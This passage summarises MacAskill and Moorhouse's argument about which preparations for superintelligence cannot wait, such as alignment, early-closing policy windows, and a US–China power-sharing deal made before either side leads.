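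MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask which preparations can wait until an aligned superintelligence is available to help. They accept that some can. For example, if AI will soon discover drugs much faster than people do, investing heavily in human-led drug discovery today has limited value. They think a problem can't wait if it will arise before that help is available. A group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and it would then control whatever superintelligence came later. Making AI safe in the first place is the clearest case, because nobody can rely on an aligned superintelligence to work out how to align it.

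They also argue that some opportunities close early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and may agree on new rules for outer space by about 2027. The last major space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their jobs for years, so those in charge when superintelligence arrives may have been chosen well before.

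MacAskill and Moorhouse's most unusual example is a deal that rivals can make only while none of them knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that superintelligence brings to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has built it, the winner has no reason to share. A country with superintelligence might also break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very hard. They hope AI can help with that too, but the two countries would need a way to enforce the deal in place before either was far enough ahead to ignore it.
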